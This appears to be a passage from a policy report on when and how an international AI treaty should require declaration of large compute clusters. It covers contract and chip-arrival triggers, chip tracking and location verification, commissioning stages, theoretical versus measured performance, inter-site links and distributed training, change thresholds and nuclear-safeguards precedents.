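The reporting burden would have been small. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each.

The department never adopted the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) as proposed but not enacted, and the order it was based on is no longer in force. But the department had already collected some information through a mandatory survey in January 2024.

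Another American rule required companies to report planned capacity as processing performance, so no conversion from megawatts was necessary. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies using one exemption from export licensing had to notify the department at least 25 days before shipping certain chips. If the chips were for a cluster, the notice had to include the total processing performance of all the cluster's chips "once the cluster is complete". A company planning a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have reported a total of about 1.6 billion, even if the first shipment contained only a few chips.

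The department abandoned that rule in the spring of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that a later draft also tied export licences to planned computing capacity. The government withdrew that draft in March 2026, and a former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. Such export rules would not cover clusters that a country builds with its own chips.

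The European Union has a forward-looking rule in force, though it applies to AI models and not to clusters. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the AI Act's text as of July 2026, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the requirement for classing its model as a systemic risk is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. If the company fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as posing a systemic risk.

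The two-week deadline would be much quicker for clusters than a quarterly report, but it would start only when the owner knew that a site would pass the threshold. An owner could claim not to have known until the last chip order. A treaty could limit that excuse by listing the contracts that count as knowledge. The Commission's power to designate a model would also be worth copying, because it would let inspectors add a site to the register based on permits and satellite images, without the owner's agreement.

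### A firm-commitment test

Under a firm-commitment test, a plan becomes declarable only when abandoning it would cost the owner a substantial amount of money. Ohio's electricity contracts are a useful model. According to the Buckeye Institute, they last 12 years, carry steep exit penalties and require customers to pay for at least 85% of their contracted load. A customer who contracts for 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. The study fee was $10,000 to $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys, which is negligible beside the $38 billion that Epoch estimates for a gigawatt of computing.

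Before it had signed contracts, AEP used a looser test for its forecasts, counting only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign. Using that test in a treaty would give earlier notice but include more projects that later fail. Readiness to sign is also harder to verify than a signed contract, which has a date and a second party. Other US states are adopting special electricity terms to discourage speculation (Martucci 2026, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*), so governments may increasingly have suitable contracts to rely on.

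A grid contract cannot be the only test, because some owners generate their own power and a state-owned project may proceed without any contract that outsiders would recognise. The treaty could require a declaration within two weeks of whichever comes first: a binding contract for enough electricity to exceed the threshold, an order for enough generators or chips to exceed it, or the start of construction on a site designed to exceed it. The start of construction would serve as a backstop, since satellites can often detect it. It would work less well for a converted factory, where the first visible sign may be as minor as the new road at Colossus.

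Under this test, a project goes undeclared between the decision to go ahead and the first binding contract. An owner could also delay signing to keep a project off the register, but would risk losing its place in the queue for electricity or chips. That risk deters delay more than anything in the chemical treaty does, since a company under that treaty loses little by delaying its formal decision.

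Contracted capacity can also be transferred. Vorys notes that an AEP Ohio customer can, under certain conditions, ask the utility to assign up to 25% of its contracted capacity to someone else, so the holder of a 400 MW contract could transfer 100 MW. The declaration should be attached to the site and updated whenever capacity is transferred. Otherwise, the same 100 MW could be counted twice or not at all.

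### Confidential filing and withdrawal

Confidential filing would partly answer the secrecy objection. The 2024 US proposal would have protected companies' reports under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the President finds that withholding the information would harm national defence. An international inspectorate could similarly keep the company's name and the exact site confidential, and still warn other states by telling them only the country, the approximate capacity and the expected opening year. The owner would have to release more before construction, when inspectors need to plan their visits.

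A state that refused to disclose even that much could submit a sealed, dated declaration for inspectors to open when construction began. This would settle later arguments about when the owner had committed to the project, but it is a poor substitute for a confidential notice because it would give nobody any warning before construction began.

Owners should be able to withdraw abandoned plans without a penalty under the treaty. They will already have paid to leave their contracts, and a penalty would encourage them to declare late or leave abandoned projects on the register. Under the US proposal, a company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters, and the same rule would suit withdrawn plans. During that time, inspectors could check satellite images to see whether work at the site had stopped. An owner who revived the project would have to submit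 a new declaration and wait out a new notice period before resuming construction.

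## Should declaration wait for chips, commissioning or measured peak?

An electricity contract is good evidence that an owner has committed to a large site, but it gives inspectors nothing to count. A treaty could instead require declaration when chips arrive, when engineers commission the cluster, or when its peak has been measured. Each later step would give inspectors firmer evidence but leave other states less time to respond. Of these three events, only the arrival of chips should trigger a declaration, as a second duty after early notice of the site. Commissioning and measured peak are more useful for updating and checking an existing declaration.

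### The case for following chips

Some researchers think a treaty should track chips from the factory to the data centre and focus less on buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start from the possibility of training one model across many sites. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and a load of about 6 MW, roughly that of 5,500 American homes. The world already had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 MW, so the state could probably hide its chips in ordinary-looking data centres.

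They also point out that most data centres have little to do with AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to other work. AI's share has probably grown since then, but a rule that covered every medium-sized data centre would still apply to halls that run governments' classified networks. Inspectors would have to negotiate access to these halls and would find no AI chips inside.

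Chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could watch a few dozen factories instead of searching the world for data halls.

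Scher and Thiergart still conclude that a treaty would benefit from monitoring both chips and data-centre construction. Monitoring both is sounder because a record of chips shows where capacity is now, but not where an owner has prepared space and power for more.

### What counts as arrival

The duty to declare could start with the first chip to reach a site, or with the delivery that takes installed capacity over the threshold. The first building at Abilene holds about 700 racks of roughly 180 H100-equivalents each. Under the second rule, with a threshold of 101,000 H100-equivalents, the owner would not have to declare the building until about the 550th rack, when almost four-fifths of the equipment would already be inside.

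Requiring declaration at the first chip would avoid that delay, but it would also cover thousands of small sites that will never grow. A treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring the owner to give notice before the first delivery if the site's planned capacity is above the threshold, and otherwise before the delivery that would take the site above the threshold.

Owners might also try to delay declaration by keeping chips in a nearby warehouse until the last moment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prevents this by counting chips even when they are still in their crates. However, a distributor's storeroom with a single modern rack would exceed the treaty's limit, so the register would include many places where nobody is computing anything.

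### The register in the draft treaty

Article V of the draft contains the most detailed rules yet proposed for declaring chips. The states would send their declarations to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body.

| Duty | Deadline | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| First register | Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force | Location, type and number of chips in each covered cluster, their interconnects, and serial numbers where available |
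| Updated register | At least every 90 days | A corrected version of the same list |
| Planned transfer of chips | At least 14 days before the move | Notice to the inspectorate, which must approve the move and may send observers |
| Emergency transfer | As soon as practicable | Notice to the inspectorate, which then checks what happened |

The register alone would often be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 doubled its capacity in about two months in spring 2026, so the whole expansion could have happened between two updates. The transfer notices would still have recorded the new chips, since the owner could not have moved them in without giving notice.

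The first deadline, in Article V, gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the work to take much longer. They expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and to keep searching for the smallest covered clusters for two years. If a treaty set its threshold near 101,000, authorities would find all the covered clusters on the first day of this timeline.

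The transfer rule applies to any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, so it would need an exception for repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year, or more than one a day. If each spare came from another site and required its own 14-day notice, failed chips would stay in their racks for weeks. Owners could avoid this by declaring a stock of spares and keeping it on site.

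### Sites with no chips

No article of the draft covers a site that has no chips yet. Article V begins with existing clusters. Article VI covers the production, sale and transfer of new chips and their installation "in declared CCCs" (covered chip clusters). An owner would therefore have to declare a new hall before filling it, and in practice the first transfer notice would have to name the destination. That could give the inspectorate only 14 days' warning of a building that had been under construction for two years.

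The finished buildings at Meta's Hyperion site may have no working chips until the end of 2028. If the racks arrive shortly before that, then under a rule of this kind Meta could finish a large part of one of the world's biggest AI sites without the United States having to declare it.

The omission is partly deliberate, since the draft controls growth by controlling chips. Its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling. An empty hall is less of a threat if its owner cannot get the chips to fill it. However, according to the notes to Article V, states may have to build more data-centre space to bring scattered chips together, and the draft does not specify when they must announce this construction.

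Owners would also benefit from a rule requiring earlier declaration. Under the draft, inspectors should be able to reach declared facilities, with a suggested limit of 12 hours' travel from an airport with scheduled international flights. An owner who first contacted the inspectorate when the chips were ready to ship might learn only then that the finished building was too far from such an airport.

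### What the supply chain would have to provide

Chip arrival works as a trigger for declaration only if inspectors also have a record of chips that never reached their intended destination. That requires a permanent ID for each chip, a count at the factory, and a record of every transfer.

The early links in this chain are the easiest. Under the draft, inspectors would track memory production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly, and any plant they could not track would have to halt production. Host governments would have to cooperate. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its diplomatic status, and China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

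The record becomes patchy once a chip is sold. According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA sells some chips directly, some through server builders and some through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under US export rules, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. A treaty would have to require every seller in the chain to report each handover. It could also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended this in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*.

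Chips already in circulation are even harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2025 data from Epoch AI covering 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but had located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Its current database covers a much larger share. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. One million would be enough for nine clusters above a threshold of 101,000, and tracking only newly made chips from the factory would reveal none of them.

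### Proving that chips have arrived

Inspectors can trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, then check the serial numbers in the hall. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge the documents, and a 2026 criminal case suggests that they can fake the hardware too. US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left the country.

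The same trick would work under an AI treaty. A state could declare 100,000 chips in one hall, show inspectors a hall of dummies, and run the real chips somewhere else. Inspectors could catch this by checking that the equipment works. Many AI chips contain a cryptographic key that inspectors can use to verify the chip's identity, but only when the chip has power. Inspectors could therefore count boxes on delivery day but might have to wait some weeks to confirm what was in them.

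Chips could also help report their own location. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. A quick reply shows that the chip cannot be far away, because signals take time to travel. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET judges the cost feasible but not trivial, and thinks people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

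The method's main shortcoming for this purpose is that it works only after crews have installed the chips and connected them to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion on the road or in a warehouse. It also gives only a general location, which may not distinguish one hall from its neighbour. It could confirm that declared chips had stayed in the right country, but establishing the installed capacity would still require a count at the site.

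US law may soon require something similar for exports. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. Negotiators were still discussing it as part of the annual defence bill on 18 November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The semiconductor industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Even if the bill passes, it will not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest known sites are.

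### Four moments in commissioning

Commissioning sounds like a single event, but it includes at least four, and a treaty would have to specify which one it meant.

| Event | What becomes possible | Evidence of the date | How an owner could shift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | Each server can compute by itself | Electricity meters and technicians' records | Hide the first load among cooling and other equipment |
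| Network joining | Many servers can share one task | Cabling records and logs from the network switches | Leave the last links unconnected |
| Acceptance test | The buyer can take over the system | A certificate signed by buyer and supplier | Postpone the signature, or build in-house and sign nothing |
| First real workload | Users can train or run models | Job logs and customers' records | Describe the work as a test |

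The acceptance test would be a poor trigger for declaration, because owners can start training a model on a cluster before they have formally accepted all of it. Training at the first Colossus, for example, may have begun on only part of the cluster. The test does leave the best paperwork, since the supplier usually wants to be paid and the buyer wants proof that the system works.

The first real workload comes too late for a different reason. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, would take less than three hours to perform 10^24 operations, the most their draft allows for a training run. A one-day stress test at the same rate would perform more than eight times as many. Inspectors could not tell a test from a forbidden training run by its size, so an owner could train a model and call it a test.

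The draft addresses this with a separate rule on training. States must report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The first large run on a new cluster would therefore need approval even if the owner had declared the chips weeks earlier. The rule depends on inspectors already being at the site, which is another reason to require a declaration before commissioning.

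### The closest match to the first nuclear material

The original nuclear rule set its deadline at 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. The arrival of chips is the closest equivalent in terms of what inspectors have to account for. Chips come from outside, in countable units, and the supplier has records of the sale.

Of the steps in commissioning, connecting the servers to a network is the closest match to introducing uranium into an enrichment plant. Unconnected servers cannot train a large model, just as a plant without uranium cannot enrich anything. Power-on is too early because the owner then has only many small, separate computers. The acceptance test and the first workload are too late because by then the cluster can already do everything the treaty is concerned with.

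Joining halls into one network is harder for outsiders to detect than bringing uranium into a plant. Uranium has to enter through a gate and usually comes from another supplier, while the owner's own staff can connect the last cables unseen inside a closed building. A duty that began when the halls were joined would therefore be hard to enforce, but joining them would make a good deadline for completing a duty that began earlier. A treaty could forbid an owner to join the halls until inspectors had checked the cabling against the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already imposes a similar restriction on new Schedule 1 facilities.

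### Counting a site that is partly ready

Large sites are rarely wholly commissioned or idle. A site with 120,000 H100-equivalents in its racks might have 60,000 running users' models, 30,000 connected and being tested, and 30,000 with power but no network.

| What the treaty counts | Total (H100-equivalents) | Above 101,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 60,000 | No |
| Chips joined to the network | 90,000 | No |
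| Chips with power | 120,000 | Yes |
| Chips in place | 120,000 | Yes |

Counting only commissioned chips would reward an owner for leaving the last hall unfinished. The owner could keep 90,000 chips in commission for a year and connect the remaining 30,000 in the week they were needed. This rule would also invite disputes about which chips were commissioned, like the disagreement in April 2026 over how many buildings at Abilene were running.

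The safer rule is to count every chip in place and record each hall's status separately. The register would list the site above at 120,000 chips, with 60,000 in use, 30,000 under test and 30,000 unconnected. Inspectors could then plan visits before each network link went live, and a dispute about whether a hall was "operational" would affect only that hall's recorded status, not whether the site was registered.

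### Theoretical and measured performance

Supercomputer owners have published both kinds of figure for decades. The TOP500 list, which ranks the fastest known supercomputers twice a year, gives an Rpeak and an Rmax for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, the combined speed of all the processors if none ever had to wait. Rmax is the speed the machine reached while solving a very large set of linear equations. In November 2024 the top machine was El Capitan, at a US national laboratory in California. Its Rmax was 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, 63% of its Rpeak of 2.75 × 10^18.

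These tests use 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but not much for AI. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 990 trillion at 16 bits. A cluster of 120,000 H100s could therefore score at most about 8 × 10^18 on the TOP500 test, less than a tenth of a 10^20 threshold. A treaty that relied on measured peak would have to specify the number format and the task as well as the speed.

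In AI training, engineers usually report utilisation, which compares the arithmetic a model needs with what the chips could do in theory:

utilisation = operations the training requires per second ÷ theoretical peak

Training achieves well below 100% of the chips' peak performance because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic.

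The choice of measure can decide whether a site is declarable. For a cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents:

theoretical peak = 120,000 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second

delivered at 40% utilisation = 0.40 × 1.19 × 10^20 ≈ 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second

With a threshold of 10^20, the cluster would have to be declared based on its theoretical peak, although its measured performance is less than half the threshold. If the threshold applied to measured performance, an owner who always achieved 40% of theoretical peak could install about 250,000 H100-equivalents before passing it.

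Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. If the treaty set a limit of 5 × 10^19 on measured performance, the cluster would be below it at 40% utilisation and above it at 43%, a difference within the range that Meta reported for a single model. The site could become declarable because a programmer improved the code, and stop being declarable when its users switched to a model that suited the chips less well. Theoretical peak changes only when someone adds, removes or replaces a chip, or alters what the chip can do. The draft treaty avoids this problem because it defines "effective" computing capacity as the sum of the chips' rated performance.

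### Why measurement comes late

Nobody can measure a cluster's peak until the chips are in place, the network works and engineers have corrected the worst faults. By that stage the cluster can probably train a model, so a declaration that waited for measured peak would give no advance warning of the capacity.

A measured peak also depends on the operator, who chooses the day, the software and the number of chips that take part. An operator with 120,000 chips could test them in two groups of 60,000 and never produce a result for the whole cluster. The operator could also run the test badly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has this weakness because it uses test runs to define a plant's capacity. To spot a poor effort, inspectors would need to know the best result that the hardware could achieve. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems in verification. It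 involves using a workload and a cluster's specifications to estimate the highest possible utilisation and the power draw that should go with it.

### What measurement can still do

A high measured result is strong evidence that a state has declared too few chips, though a low result means little. Suppose a state declares 90,000 H100-equivalents, which have a theoretical peak of 8.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. If inspectors see the cluster sustain 9.5 × 10^19 in the same format, the declaration must be wrong. A result of 6 × 10^19 is possible, but it would mean a utilisation of 67%, well above what Meta achieved, and would justify recounting the chips.

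A test can also show that separate halls can work as one cluster. If two halls together train a model almost twice as fast as one hall alone, the link between them is good enough for this. A poor result would not prove that the halls can't work as one cluster, since the operator could have slowed the link during the test.

A measured speed is most useful after the declaration, when inspectors want to know what the cluster has been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an owner records the work its chips have done to show that too little time remains for a forbidden training run. The check requires a realistic figure for the cluster's speed. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If the owner's records cover only 9 × 10^25, about a quarter of the month's computing is unaccounted for. That is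 some 30 times the largest training run the draft allows. If inspectors used the theoretical peak instead, an honest owner with complete records would seem to be hiding 60% of the work.

### Installed power in European law

The European Union already bases the duty to report on installed equipment, while the reports themselves contain measured figures, such as the energy a site used over the year. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, applies to data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. An operator therefore cannot avoid reporting by running the machines below capacity.

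Five hundred kilowatts would run about 360 H100s at the power density of the first Colossus cluster, or about 615 H100-equivalents with the Blackwell chips at Abilene. The directive therefore applies to much smaller sites than a treaty with a threshold of 101,000 would, though not to clusters near the draft treaty's limit of 16. European operators already have to work out their installed power, so reporting it under a treaty would add little work.

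The directive would be a weak source of warning, however. It covers all kinds of computing and exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, which may include the sites other states most want to know about. Reports are due each May for the previous calendar year, so a hall that opened in January 2026 might not appear until May 2027, by which time its owner could have filled several more.

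## When does an expansion or a new network link need a fresh declaration?

Annual reports like those under the European directive would miss most changes to a large AI site, because owners add halls within months and can alter a network in minutes. A treaty therefore needs a rule for changes at registered sites. The most workable rule would require notice before an owner adds a substantial number of chips or installs a fast link between sites, and would leave software changes to periodic reports. It would also apply to the total number of chips on a site, whether or not the halls are connected.

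### How a cluster grows without new buildings

The simplest way to enlarge a cluster is to run optical fibre between two halls and connect it to network switches at each end. The halls can be far apart. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they could work on the same training job. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*.

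Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the dedicated network has 120,000 miles of fibre. Microsoft laid some of it for this network and had bought the rest years earlier. Inspectors who looked only for new trenches would have missed the older fibre.

Operators can also change the connections between fibres that are already in place. An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fibre to another, often with tiny movable mirrors. If fibres from two halls already run to such a switch, an operator can join or separate the halls' networks by typing a command. The mirrors move in a fraction of a second, although restarting a training job on the new layout takes longer.

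Other changes happen entirely in software. Operators can configure which machines the switches allow to exchange data, or change the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Cloud schedulers typically keep each training job in one region to avoid slow long-distance links, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026). An operator can lift that restriction without changing any cables. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that already moves work between sites as demand changes.

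Google Cloud sells a similar arrangement. It says its Virgo network can join 134,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in a single data centre, and more than a million across several sites. It attributes the larger figure to two software systems, JAX and Pathways.

The times in this table are rough estimates, except that the last row follows from how the method works.

| Change | Likely time | Evidence it leaves |
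|---|---|---|
| Laying new fibre between sites | Months or longer | Permits, trenches, contractors' records |
| Connecting fibre already in the ground | Days to weeks | Equipment orders, technicians' records |
| Resetting an optical switch | Under a second | Switch logs |
| Dividing or merging a network in software | Seconds to minutes | Configuration records |
| Training across sites over existing links | No change to the network | Job logs, traffic between the sites |

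### Training over slow links

Conventional training needs fast links because it keeps all the chips synchronised. *Agora* (2026) describes the usual requirements as hundreds of gigabits per second between devices and delays of a few microseconds. Light takes more than five milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, hundreds of times longer than those delays.

A method from Google called DiLoCo reduces the need for fast links by letting groups of chips work separately for a while. Each group starts with the same model, trains it on different data for a fixed number of steps, H, and then reports how far its copy has moved. For M groups, a central program calculates:

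average change = (1/M) × sum over all groups of (starting weights − weights after H steps)

The weights are the numbers that make up the model. The program uses the average to update the shared model, sends the result back, and the groups start again. Because the groups communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, the total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version sends the model in fragments, which also lowers the peak traffic.

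*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further by letting the groups run at different speeds. The central program waits for a minimum number of groups, and a group that fails can rejoin later. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). At 16 bits per parameter, sending one full copy of that model over a 2 Gbit/s link takes 96 seconds. Conventional training would leave the chips idle for most of that time, and Douillard says the new method was more than 20 times faster.

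The table compares the bandwidths that Microsoft and Google have published. The figure for Virgo is the total capacity Google Cloud gives, 47 petabits per second, divided by the number of chips.

| Connection | Bandwidth | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one NVIDIA rack at a Fairwater site | 14,400 Gbit/s per chip | A few metres |
| Chips in different racks at a Fairwater site | 800 Gbit/s per chip | Within the site |
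| Google's Virgo network | About 350 Gbit/s per chip | One data centre |
| Conventional training, simulated | 198 Gbit/s | Across eight data centres |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter model | 2–5 Gbit/s | Across four US regions |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, simulated | 0.84 Gbit/s | Across eight data centres |

Microsoft's two announcements give neither the capacity of the link between Atlanta and Wisconsin nor the results of a joint training run. They are good evidence that the company wants its sites to work as one cluster, but they do not show how well the sites work together.

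Google's trial used less than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth, which is the draft treaty's limit and the lowest proposed for defining a cluster. The draft would still cover such a setup, because it also counts chips that can work together over a network. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new development methods could make their agreement less effective.

The trial does not prove that slow links would be enough for the largest models. A model 100 times the size would have 100 times as much data to send at each exchange, though engineers could compress the data or have the groups communicate less often. The Google team also simulated millions of chips but used only thousands of real ones. Still, the results are encouraging, as models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on Google's benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

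Owners may also divide a site for innocent reasons. In the simulations, 2.4 million chips working in step did useful work only 40% of the time, because each failure interrupted all of them. Dividing them into eight groups raised this to 80%. A treaty that defined a cluster by its fast links might count one such site as eight smaller clusters, even though all eight were training the same model.

### Two halls of 60,000

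Suppose an owner has two halls on separate sites, each with 60,000 H100-equivalents, and a treaty sets its declaration threshold at 100,000. Neither hall has to be declared on its own. If the owner links them, they could count as a single cluster of 120,000 under the treaty. The treaty's rule on links would determine when the owner had to declare it.

| Date | Event | Rule that requires a declaration |
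|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The second hall receives its chips; empty fibre ducts already connect the sites | Ability to link |
| 1 June | Crews finish installing the fibre and switches | Link installed |
| 1 September | A training job uses both halls for the first time | Link in use |

A rule that counted only links in use would give the least warning and be the easiest to evade. The owner could join the halls for a weekend and separate them before inspectors arrived. Proving that the link had been used would depend on job logs and traffic records, most of which the owner controls.

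A rule based on the ability to link would give the earliest notice, but it is hard to limit. Douillard says data centres can already achieve 2 to 5 Gbit/s over existing internet connections. If that speed is enough, almost any two data centres in the world could link, and the treaty would have to treat them all as one cluster.

An installed link is a better basis for treating separate sites as one cluster, because inspectors can examine the fibre, count the switch ports and compare both with purchase records. The rule should add up the bandwidth of all the links between two sites. Otherwise, an owner could get around a limit of 100 Gbit/s by installing ten 90 Gbit/s links, which total 900 Gbit/s. Fibre should count once the equipment at both ends is in place, even if the owner has switched that equipment off.

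Within a single site, the treaty should count all the chips, whether or not they are linked. Crews can connect neighbouring halls quickly and out of sight. The owner also gains less from the link than the threshold implies, because it only speeds up a forbidden run that one hall could carry out alone. At 40% of theoretical peak, one hall would reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in just under 12 hours, and the linked halls would reach it in just under six.

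### Adding up phases and operators

A site-wide total also prevents an owner from treating each phase as a new, smaller site. If phase one had 60,000 H100-equivalents and phase two added another 60,000 a year later, the second phase would take the site past the threshold even if it had its own building permit, electricity meter and network.

Several companies may share a site, as they do at Abilene. If the treaty counted only the chips that one company owned, two companies could each install 60,000 on neighbouring plots and rent both halls to the same customer. The chip total should therefore include neighbouring halls if the same company owns them, runs their network or has the right to use them for a single job.

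The total capacity a customer can use also matters when the sites are far apart. Microsoft says its Fairwater network supports OpenAI, which also uses Oracle's chips at Abilene. A register organised by operator would list the two separately and would not show how much capacity OpenAI could use in all. States could ask large customers for an annual figure covering all their suppliers. A high figure should not trigger a declaration by itself, because a customer may rent thousands of chips in dozens of places just to run a chatbot close to its users.

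### How large a change is worth reporting

Owners add and remove chips all the time, so the treaty needs a minimum size for reportable changes. A percentage alone works poorly. Ten per cent of a site with 120,000 H100-equivalents is 12,000, but ten per cent of Colossus 2, at Epoch AI's estimate for June 2026, is about 111,000. The owner of a site that size could add more capacity than a new cluster needs to be declarable, without reporting it.

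A fixed threshold can require too many reports when a cluster grows quickly. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 grew by 556,000 H100-equivalents in about two months. With a threshold of 10,000, its owner would have had to file 55 reports, almost one a day. With a threshold of 50,000, it would have had to file 11. The treaty could set the threshold at 10% or 50,000, whichever is smaller, and let one notice cover a whole phase if it gave the final total and the expected dates. The owner would then have to report only the start and finish of the phase and any departure from the plan.

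The treaty must require each change to be measured from the last declared total. Suppose the owner of a site with 120,000 H100-equivalents adds 9,000 every month. Each addition is below the 12,000 minimum, so if additions were counted separately, the site could reach 228,000 in a year without a report. If they were counted from the last declaration, the second addition would bring the increase to 18,000 and require a notice. The same rule would apply if the owner raised capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones.

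### A lower threshold for leaving the register

A site near the threshold could move on and off the register whenever its owner removed chips for repair, unless the threshold for leaving were lower than the one for entering. Suppose a site's capacity is 103,000 H100-equivalents in January, 98,000 in February, 102,000 in March and 97,000 in April. With a single threshold of 100,000, it would enter the register twice and leave it twice in four months. If sites entered at 100,000 but could leave only below 80,000, it would stay on the register throughout.

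The gap should be wider than normal variation but narrow enough that an owner who has really reduced a site can leave. Twenty per cent is a guess, since nobody has published figures on how much the installed capacity of large sites fluctuates.

A lower exit threshold doesn't solve the problem for linked sites. If the owner of the two 60,000 halls disconnects them, the total for each site falls from 120,000 to 60,000, far below the exit threshold. An owner with an optical switch could disconnect and reconnect them every week. Linked sites should therefore stay on the register as one cluster until inspectors confirm that the equipment joining them has been physically removed.

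### How nuclear regulators sort changes

The UK government's draft *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* would have required advance notice of some changes to a nuclear plant but not others. An operator planning a "repurposed facility" would have had to notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) when it made the decision and again at least 200 days before starting work. It would have had 15 days to report any other design change. The draft defined repurposing to include changes in a plant's design capacity or maximum inventory, as well as its type.

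The regulations became law with both points altered. They took effect on 10 July 2026, according to ONR's *Technical Assessment Guide*. The UK government's response to the consultation, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), narrowed repurposing to a change in the type of facility, such as turning a fuel fabrication plant into a store, as ONR had requested. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* refers to a change of "type or purpose", which is slightly wider.

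| Change at a UK plant | Draft of August 2025 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New type of facility | At the decision, then 200 days before work starts | The same |
| Larger design capacity, same type | At the decision, then 200 days before work starts | Within 23 days of completion |
| Other design changes | Within 15 days | Within 23 days of completion |

An operator that repurposes a plant must also submit an as-built description of it at least 200 days before nuclear material first arrives. The IAEA's deadline is 180 days before, so ONR has a 20-day margin. The American rules for chemical laboratories also leave a margin.

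The UK must report design changes to the IAEA within 30 days, and the 23 days are part of that period. The old rules let operators use all 30, which could leave ONR no time to check their reports. A minister told the House of Lords in June that operators would now have 23 days and ONR seven, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026).

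In the United States, the regulator decides for each nuclear plant which changes require advance notice. Under 10 CFR 75.10, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the operator of a plant covered by the US agreement with the IAEA must give 180 days' notice before starting any modification of a type named in its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a shorter period in an emergency. The operator can report other relevant modifications after completing them, with its next report of a change in nuclear material.

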